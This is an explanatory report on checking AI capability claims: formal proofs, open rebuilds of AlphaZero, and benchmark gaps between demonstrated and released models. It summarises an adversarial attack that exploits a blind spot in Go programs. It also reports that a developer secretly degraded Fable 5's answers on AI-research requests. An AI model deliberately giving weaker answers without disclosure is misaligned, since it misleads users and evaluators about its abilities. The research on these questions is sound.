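The power keeps growing, so both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of *n*, which is all the conjecture requires. They grow very slowly, though, and are far below the roughly 2^*n* operations that the best known method takes. The result also leaves open the more famous question of whether P equals NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that settling that question would need new methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily.

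Anthropic's proof comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and the company said at publication that no human mathematician had checked it (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). This matters less than for an ordinary paper, because Lean has checked the steps. People mainly need to read the statement, which has much simpler ingredients than Yang–Mills theory but still takes some care. Anthropic claims the result "over every field" in its title, meaning every number system with the usual arithmetic. In some of these systems 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. The theorem has to be about a different polynomial in those systems.

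The two proofs appeared about four hours apart, and 张 reports that they share some ideas but differ at key steps. If the first proof has been checked, the second adds little support for the theorem. It adds more to the evidence about AI capability, because unreleased systems from two companies solved the same 47-year-old problem.

### The lattice results

A computer can check the proof of a theorem about cryptography, but people have to judge what the theorem means for the security of real systems. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 27 November that AI companies would soon release a major breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking that posed no imminent danger to systems in use. Three days later, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model, with proofs that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. Lattice cryptography hides information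 in regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about highly structured grids much faster than expected. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

Nobody can demonstrate this attack in the usual way, by decrypting something, because no existing quantum computer is large enough to run such an algorithm at a useful scale. The main evidence is therefore the proof, which establishes how the algorithm's running time grows but not whether anyone's messages are at risk. To assess that risk, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, compared the algorithm with the systems in use. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the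 main US standards. It expects the attack to improve, and still advises organisations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. These conclusions are expert judgements, and later work could overturn them even if Anthropic's proofs are correct.

### A correct result and an autonomous one

A checked proof shows that the theorem is true. If experts had failed for decades to prove the theorem, the proof is also strong evidence that whatever produced it is capable. An unreliable agent could complete a single tax return correctly by luck, but not 73,000 lines of valid mathematics. The proof is much weaker evidence for the other parts of the claim, such as which system found it.

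A company's current product may be unable to produce a proof that its unreleased model found. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum information, left a problem open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that he tried GPT 5.5 on it and made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI sent him a solution by an internal model. The difference may lie in the model or in how much time and computing power OpenAI spent, and readers can't tell which from the solution.

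Human guidance also leaves little trace in a finished proof. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often certain number systems fail to have unique factorisation into primes. According to Radar Digital's article *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems using the proof assistant Lean. Pagano might have only chosen the problem, or he might have supplied the central idea and steered the agents away from dead ends. The Lean files could be identical in both cases, so the best evidence of his role is his and the company's accounts, along with any record of his instructions.

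The number of lines that people wrote doesn't measure how much they contributed to a proof. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (2026), Lu, Deng and colleagues describe how AI agents translated a difficult proof from quantum computing into 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. The agents wrote every line, but people supervised them, partly to prevent "statement drift", in which the formal statements gradually move away from the intended ones. Describing the code as entirely AI-written would be accurate but would leave out what the supervisors did.

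It can also be unclear whether the system had seen other people's unpublished ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague had put drafts of their work on the Navier–Stokes problem into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. The company told him that the model had not looked up user data, but it did not answer when he asked again about training. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work in advance. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether the model was trained on the drafts.

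The running time and number of agents are also known only from the developer. OpenAI said that an unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours with 10,000 agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. This total leaves out any earlier failed attempts.

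The most important missing figure is again the number of failures. OpenAI's models produced 722 papers, which would mean a success rate of about 90% if they tried 800 problems but under 2% if they tried 50,000. Outsiders can't easily measure the rate by setting the same problems again, because the solutions are now public and later models may have learned them. A fixed set of unpublished problems avoids this. In February 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved six of the ten problems in one such set, First Proof, according to a monthly roundup by Anthropic (2026).

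A proof does not show which parts a model contributed, but its authors can record this. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper on a two-dimensional relative of the Yang–Mills problem, does so in three paragraphs. It names GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and identifies the seven lemmas and propositions they helped prove. It credits the main ideas to the human authors, says they had them by February 2026, and lists talks in Leipzig and Stanford where they presented them that spring. Readers have to take most of this on trust, but people who attended the talks can confirm part of it.

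## Rebuilding the system: AlphaZero and its open copies

Nobody can measure a chess program's strength without playing against it, whereas a computer can check a proof without the system that found it. If the original program is unavailable, outsiders can try to replicate the claimed result with a system they build themselves. Programmers did this with AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in December 2017 and never released. AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and the board game Go. DeepMind said AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, without losing a game.

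### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move and a prediction *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A tree search then explores possible continuations, favouring moves with a high *p*, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. In a match, the program plays the move that the search has explored most.

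During training, the program starts with random weights and plays against itself. It adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²,

where *z* is the game's actual result, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and θ stands for the weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and an improved network makes the next search better.

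This method needs the rules of the game but no human games, which made it much easier to copy. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had learned partly from hundreds of thousands of games by strong players. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) reports that attempts to replicate AlphaGo made no progress, partly because few people had access to that much data. Replication efforts grew quickly after October 2017, when DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned only by playing itself.

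### The first match and the objections to it

AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing 72. It played White in 25 of its wins. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale used for Deep Blue.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the result meant little because of the conditions (his full comments are in Doggers, *AlphaZero Chess*). DeepMind had given both programs exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, and a fixed limit made that work useless. DeepMind had also used a year-old version of Stockfish and run it on 64 threads (parallel streams of calculation), far more than anyone had properly tested.

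Romstad also complained about the hash table, the memory where a chess program stores positions it has already analysed so that it doesn't analyse them again. Stockfish had one gigabyte. At the 70 million positions a second that DeepMind reported, it examined about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, which leaves a quarter of a byte for each. Stockfish doesn't need to store every position, but it must have been constantly overwriting useful results.

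AlphaZero played its match against Stockfish on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura mixed up training and playing when he objected that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. Romstad made the better point that DeepMind's "4 hours of learning" was misleading, since four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one.

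### The second match

A year later DeepMind published the results of a much longer match in *Science*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports 155 wins and six losses for AlphaZero in 1,000 games. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) gives further details of Stockfish's settings.

| | 2017 match | 2018 paper |
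| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in the computer chess championship |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead (95% interval) | 100 (68 to 134) | 52 (44 to 60) |

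The intervals assume the games were independent, which is doubtful when two programs repeatedly start from the same position. In *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018), the news site ChessBase described the new result as roughly the same as the old one and gave it as +104 Elo, but the published totals give only half that.

AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish 8 even when Stockfish ran under good conditions, but Romstad had been right that the first match exaggerated the difference. He had predicted many more draws under normal conditions, and their share rose from 72% to 84%. It isn't clear which change was responsible, because DeepMind changed the time limit, the memory and the processors together and also retrained AlphaZero.

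DeepMind answered the complaint about the old version of Stockfish by running extra matches against the newest version available on 13 January 2018. AlphaZero won those too. By the time the paper appeared in December, Stockfish 10 was out, and nobody outside DeepMind could arrange for AlphaZero to play it. AlphaZero also beat a Stockfish that had a strong opening book, though it lost more games. As for the hardware, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero.

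All of these results came from DeepMind's own tests. The company released pseudocode, an outline of the program that people can read but a computer can't run. It did not release the working code or the weights. It first published 20 games chosen by a grandmaster, then a file of 210 games against Stockfish, which *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) offers for download. Readers can study how AlphaZero played in those games, but they can't use them to recount the score of a 1,000-game match.

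### Rebuilding the Go program

On 20 October 2017, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto worked out how long a good consumer graphics card would take to repeat AlphaGo Zero's training. In *Zero performance*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, he estimated that the card would need 9.3 seconds per move (Pascutto, 2017). At about 200 moves per game and 29 million games, that comes to 1,700 years, and he asked somebody to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100.

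Other programmers suggested a smaller network, and Pascutto thought a shorter search would also work. Together these changes cut the computation needed by a factor of about 32. He started Leela Zero, an open-source project in which volunteers generated training games on their own computers and sent them to a central server. Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

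Facebook had enough hardware to do the job much faster. It began early in 2018 and released its program, ELF OpenGo, in May. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a later training run on 2,000 GPUs (graphics processors), in which the program surpassed the best human players after nine days. The team had to choose several settings that DeepMind's papers left out, including a constant that controls how readily the search tries unfamiliar moves. They tried three values for this constant in shortened training runs, and 1.5 worked best.

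An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, who had unlimited time to think. Its makers had changed the code during training, so even they couldn't train the same version again, but they published its weights, so anyone can still play against it. AlphaZero is harder to check because outsiders have a fuller account of its training but no weights.

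KataGo, which used the least computing power of these rebuilds, began as one programmer's project outside work. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs.

| Program | Builder | Computing used in training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero (Go) | DeepMind | 41 TPU-years, by Wu's estimate | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
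| Leela Zero | Pascutto and volunteers | Roughly ten times KataGo's or more | Lost 980–18 to the early ELF OpenGo; later versions were stronger than ELF |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | 74 GPU-years | Won 20–0 against professionals |
| KataGo | David Wu | 1.4 GPU-years | Won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo |

The projects used different chips, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Wu's estimate for AlphaZero may also be too low, since 5,000 TPUs running for the 13 days given in the *Science* paper would be 178 TPU-years. None of the projects published how many hours people worked. The ELF OpenGo paper has seven authors, and Wu had been working on KataGo for about a year when he described it.

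The rebuilds were not fully independent of one another. Leela Zero's volunteers sometimes used training games from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, which probably sped up its progress. KataGo departs from AlphaZero's method. It receives some information about Go tactics that AlphaZero had to learn, and its network predicts who will own each part of the board as well as who will win. Its success is good evidence that self-play works in Go, but weaker evidence that DeepMind's exact method does.

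### Rebuilding the chess program

Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent in the original match, adapted Leela Zero to chess and announced the project, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Romstad had suggested in his comments on that match that volunteers with a large network of computers might manage it.

By April 2018, Leela Chess Zero was good enough to play the grandmaster Andrew Tang in a series of very fast games. Running on one consumer graphics card, it won 37 of the 44 games, drew six and lost one, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. In February 2019 it won a cup competition against other leading chess programs.

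Leela's endgames were weak for most of 2018 because its developers had lacked a detail of how AlphaZero was trained. AlphaZero chose some moves partly at random to vary its training games. On the day the *Science* paper was dated, one of its authors, Matthew Lai, explained on a chess programming forum that AlphaZero had done this only up to move 30. In the same discussion, *Alphazero news* (2018), Pascutto called this an important difference that would explain a lot about Leela's endgames. The paper also stated that AlphaZero's search treats moves it has not yet tried as losing, whereas Leela's developers had been estimating their value in another way. They spent much of that month testing DeepMind's settings, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) lists "AlphaZero parameters are good" among its lessons.

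Enthusiasts then tried to recreate the match. The forum post *alpha zero simulation match in tcec* describes how the organisers slowed Leela down until Stockfish 8 was examining 875 positions for each of Leela's, the same ratio as in DeepMind's first match. Leela led by about 100 Elo points when the post was written, matching the 2017 result. But the games were much faster than in the original match, Stockfish had four times as much hash memory, and the games started from short prepared openings.

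In another series against Stockfish 8, Leela played at full strength and won 23 games, drew 67 and lost four. *Did 32585 outperform Alpha Zero at TCEC?* (2019) compares Leela's score of 60.1% with AlphaZero's 57.45% and concludes that Leela did better. But with only 94 games, the 95% interval for Leela's lead over Stockfish runs from about 36 to 108 Elo points. AlphaZero's lead of 52 points is well inside that interval, so the result doesn't show which program was stronger, if either was.

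### Whether a rebuild is stronger evidence than shared code

Tanksley and Wunsch argue that Leela's success is a more important confirmation than it would have been if DeepMind had shared its code, because it "leaves no question of the efficacy of the original contribution". They accept that replication without the code is also much harder, and estimate that code and weights from DeepMind would have reduced the resources needed by several orders of magnitude.

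Rebuilding a system independently tests the method better than rerunning the developer's code, because a rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. If DeepMind's program had contained a hidden flaw that helped it win, a second run would have won in the same way. Leela's programmers wrote their own code and trained their own network, so they are unlikely to have made the same error. They also showed that the method doesn't depend on Google's chips or on tricks that DeepMind didn't publish.

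Leela's results make it very plausible that AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, but they can't confirm that it won 155 games and lost six, or that it needed only four hours of training to become the stronger player. If DeepMind had released the weights, outsiders could have replayed the match under any conditions they liked. ELF OpenGo shows how quickly a replay can correct a result. Facebook first announced that the program had beaten Leela Zero 200–0. After Leela Zero's team pointed out that something was wrong, Facebook found that its set-up had given Leela Zero less time than intended. It replayed the games and corrected the score to 198–2 the day after the announcement, as *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* explains (Tian and Zitnick, 2018). Stockfish's supporters had to wait a year for DeepMind to replay its match.

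A failed rebuild would also have been hard to interpret. If Leela's developers had given up in the autumn of 2018, sceptics could have said that AlphaZero's method didn't work, although the problem might have been a missing setting, a programming error or too little computing power. Leela Zero had bugs that slowed learning in the first 10–15% of its training. Developers keep correcting such faults until the program plays well, so their success doesn't show that the published description was enough to rebuild the system.

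### Losing patterns that matches had missed

Open copies also let people look for failures that developers would leave out of a demonstration. Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladders, sequences of forced moves that beginners learn to read early. The program never fully mastered ladders, though it had beaten every professional it played.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked systematically for weaknesses in KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its own search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture.

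| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 positions | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. By 2022, many players, including professionals, had been using KataGo for three years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness.

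The same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. A conventional player this weak would be expected to win almost none. People could adapt the trick better than the adversary could. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. Other players have since used it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, a program whose code is not public.

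KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The adversary won steadily less often, and it lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, which produced a slightly altered attack that KataGo had not learned to resist. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

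Nobody outside DeepMind could run this test on AlphaGo. Training an adversary requires a copy of the program, or at least the ability to send its network any position and see the output. Trying a trick learned elsewhere only requires playing the program, which is how players beat FineArt, but AlphaGo isn't available even for that. Because the weakness appears in several programs trained in similar ways, AlphaGo may well have had it too. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Timbers and others on a private replica of AlphaZero, in which an adversary won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move.

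### When rivals match a result

Outsiders would find it much harder to rebuild a leading language model than AlphaZero. AlphaZero generated its own training data from the rules of a game, while a language model learns from enormous collections of text and other material that are seldom released. Developers also rarely describe their methods in as much detail as DeepMind did in 2018. Usually, another company instead announces a similar result with its own undisclosed system.

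A later match may support the original claim only weakly. Within a year of Cognition's report on Devin, the best agents scored far higher on a smaller version of SWE-bench. This makes Devin's score unsurprising in hindsight, but it doesn't show that Devin reached it, because the field had advanced and developers had been able to adapt their agents to a public test. Similarly, the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in February 2026 makes it more believable that Cursor's agents could write a browser in January. But writing a compiler is a different task, and Anthropic's result doesn't show how much help Cursor's agents had.

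The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad provides better evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced equal scores on its new problems in the same month, so neither had much time to learn from the other's result. The two scores are strong evidence that language models of mid-2025 could solve such problems, though they don't confirm either company's account of the test conditions.

The nearly simultaneous proofs that VP ≠ VNP are even better evidence because the problem was far harder, but the success of one company's model doesn't show how often the other's fails. Companies also have little reason to announce failed attempts to match a rival's result, so public successes may make a capability look more common than it is.

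## Testing the version released later: OpenAI's o3 and Claude Fable 5

Most outsiders couldn't rebuild a leading language model, but they can often test a later version that the developer sells under the same name. OpenAI's o3 scored much worse after its release than it had four months earlier. Evaluators could also compare two versions of Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic suspended the model and then restored it with a new safety filter.

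### o3 and the grid puzzles

When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, to announce the model's results on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving each shape to the edge, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

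ARC Prize itself tested the version of o3 now known as o3-preview, using 400 public tasks and 100 that it does not publish. At OpenAI's request, it ran the tests at two levels of computing power, one about 172 times the other. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results.

| | Lower computing power | Higher computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
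| Score on the 100 unpublished tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on the 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Estimated cost per unpublished task | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates, because o3-preview never had a public price. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model. It switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. It seems not to have updated one figure in its table in December, because the $66,772 listed for the cheaper run on the public tasks works out at about $600 per million tokens. At that rate, the cheaper run on the unpublished tasks would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the leaderboard on which ARC Prize listed the 75.7%. By comparison, people solved such tasks for about $5 each.

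OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. Those tasks are meant for training and are separate from the ones in the table. Still, the model had been trained on this kind of puzzle, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported scores of 41% at the model's low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. A fall from 75.7% to 53% on 100 tasks is too large to be due to chance. The model returned no answer for seven tasks at the medium setting, but getting all seven right would have raised its score only to 60%.

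The high setting should have been the closest match to the December tests. At that setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got about 30 of them (82%) right. Depending on the other 63 tasks, its score on the full set could have been anything from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize warned against using the 82% figure, because the answers that came back first were more often correct and the missing tasks were probably harder.

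OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. It could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and customers could not buy as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some of them from the internet. Any of these differences could have lowered the score. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, say the reasons for the discrepancy are unknown.

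Computing power probably accounts for part of it. Beger and colleagues tested the released o3 on simpler grid puzzles in text form, and its accuracy rose from 68% at the low setting to 77% at the medium setting. The effect of the practice is harder to estimate, because measuring it would require two copies of o3-preview with the same computing power, one trained on the ARC tasks and one not. OpenAI has never offered outsiders such a pair.

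The April scores show that customers did not get the system from the demonstration. They don't contradict the December scores, which ARC Prize had measured itself. ARC Prize published the prompt and the model's attempts from the expensive run, so people can still study o3-preview's answers even though they can't ask it anything new.

### The FrontierMath scores

OpenAI also announced a score for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had developed with OpenAI's funding. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models scored less than 2%, and o3 scored "a shade over 25%" in the demonstration. Epoch then tested the released model and, on 18 April, published a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

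| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Pre-release o3 | Released o3 |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch's |
| Test-time compute | "Aggressive" settings, in OpenAI's words | Probably less |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |

The larger problem set can't explain the whole gap if it included the original 180 problems. A score of 25% on those is 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 of the others, it would have scored 15.5% overall. The rest of the difference must come from the model, the scaffold, the computing power or chance, and we can't tell which from the two published scores. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version for cost and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology.

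OpenAI had partly disclosed the effect of computing power. Its December results also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later measured, but most people remembered the 25%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*, wrote that o3 had scored lower than the company "initially implied", which is fairer than calling the original figure false. Customers could get closer to 25% with o4-mini, a smaller model released on the same day as o3, which scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch's tests.

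Epoch AI changed the test again in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the earlier sets had a similar share of errors, both o3 scores were less accurate than they looked. Rescoring the December run would require o3-preview's original answers, which only OpenAI could supply. The correction also means that o3's 10% can't reliably be compared with newer results, such as Claude Fable 5's 87% on the main set of corrected problems, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

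### A special Llama 4, and scores that held up

OpenAI released o3 four months after demonstrating it, whereas Meta promoted one version of a model while releasing another. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement mentioned that the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, but anyone who downloaded Maverick got different weights. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it first appeared in 32nd place.

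Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores is good evidence that, despite these cases, developers don't generally inflate their scores, at least on that test.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
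| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the differences, including the one for Maverick, is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. The other seven developers' scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +3.1. Developers may therefore exaggerate slightly, but they are very unlikely to exaggerate by five points on average.

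Epoch tested only one model from each company and treated its own results as the correct ones. Developers also have less to gain from an elaborate scaffold on a multiple-choice test like GPQA. Most importantly, Epoch tested models that the companies had released. Scores mostly agree when the system stays the same, and the large gaps for o3 and Maverick appeared when outsiders tested a different version from the one in the announcement.

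### Claude Fable 5 before the suspension

Even while evaluators had access to Claude Fable 5, they sometimes couldn't tell which model had answered. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but added classifiers. These smaller AI systems screened each request for topics such as cybersecurity and biology.

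*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own applications, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the software recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who used the API, which connects other people's programs to the model, got a refusal instead. They could count the refusal as a failure or have Opus 4.8 try the question.

Vals AI, a testing company, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused, and the pair scored 93.18% on GPQA. When Vals AI counted the substituted answers as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Neither figure measures how much science Fable 5 knew, since the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts every refusal as a failure, even if Fable 5 knew the answer. On the company's overall index, which covers many subjects, the same change lowered the score only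 from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Other evaluators had similar trouble. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its launch, ranked it first with 64.9 points on an index of ten benchmarks, but Opus 4.8 had taken over on about 8% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The substitution may not have caused that difference, because the tasks that triggered the classifiers weren't a random sample.

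These evaluators could see the refusals, but at launch Anthropic also made Fable 5 give weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. The methods included rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings, according to the system card Anthropic released with the model (quoted in *Behold Mythos!*). Anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research in those first days could have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it. After researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to an Opus model.

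ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data policy was to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize requires the companies it tests not to retain its unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The entry is dated 9 June, which is probably the model's launch date and not the date of the test, and it doesn't show which safeguards were active.

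The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. Willison had set a script to send the model "hi" about once a minute, and in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) he records that his access ended at 9:59 pm.

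The public couldn't test Fable 5 for the next 19 days, but government researchers could examine at least part of the system. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's summary, found them "extraordinarily strong". That assessment concerns the filters rather than what the model could do.

### Before and after

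Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, had results from before and after the suspension. Its APEX-SWE benchmark covers software engineering, and APEX-Agents covers work in law, banking and consulting. The table is based on Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Test | Original | Restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| – building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
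| – diagnosing faults | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in diagnosing faults, which fits Anthropic's explanation that the new classifier flags more harmless debugging requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored about 26 points below the original Fable 5 on this part of the test. If it performed at that level on the tasks passed to it, though, the classifier would have had to intervene on about three quarters of the fault-diagnosis tasks to account for the whole drop. If every intervention made the task fail, intervening on 28% of them would be enough. The logs of the July runs could show how often the classifier intervened.

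Mercor's figures for the original also vary. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), published at the launch, reports 45.0% on APEX-Agents, with an average of 924,000 tokens and 22.6 steps per run. The July article reports 43.6%, 1.37 million tokens and 14.3 steps. Both report that the original solved 246 of the 480 tasks. Mercor may have changed its software or its way of counting between the two articles. The scores are within the margin of error, but the token counts differ too much for readers to be sure that July's baseline was the run described in June.

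A test done only after the restoration can't show whether the model changed. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that Fable 5 took first place on Senior SWE-Bench, another programming benchmark, on 7 July. It scored 29.1% on a measure that includes code quality, but nobody knows what the original version would have scored.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained in July that the model had become worse. Such complaints need to be checked by comparing results on identical tasks. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* describes an earlier case in which a benchmark's makers announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, and scores on the six tasks in both tests had barely changed.

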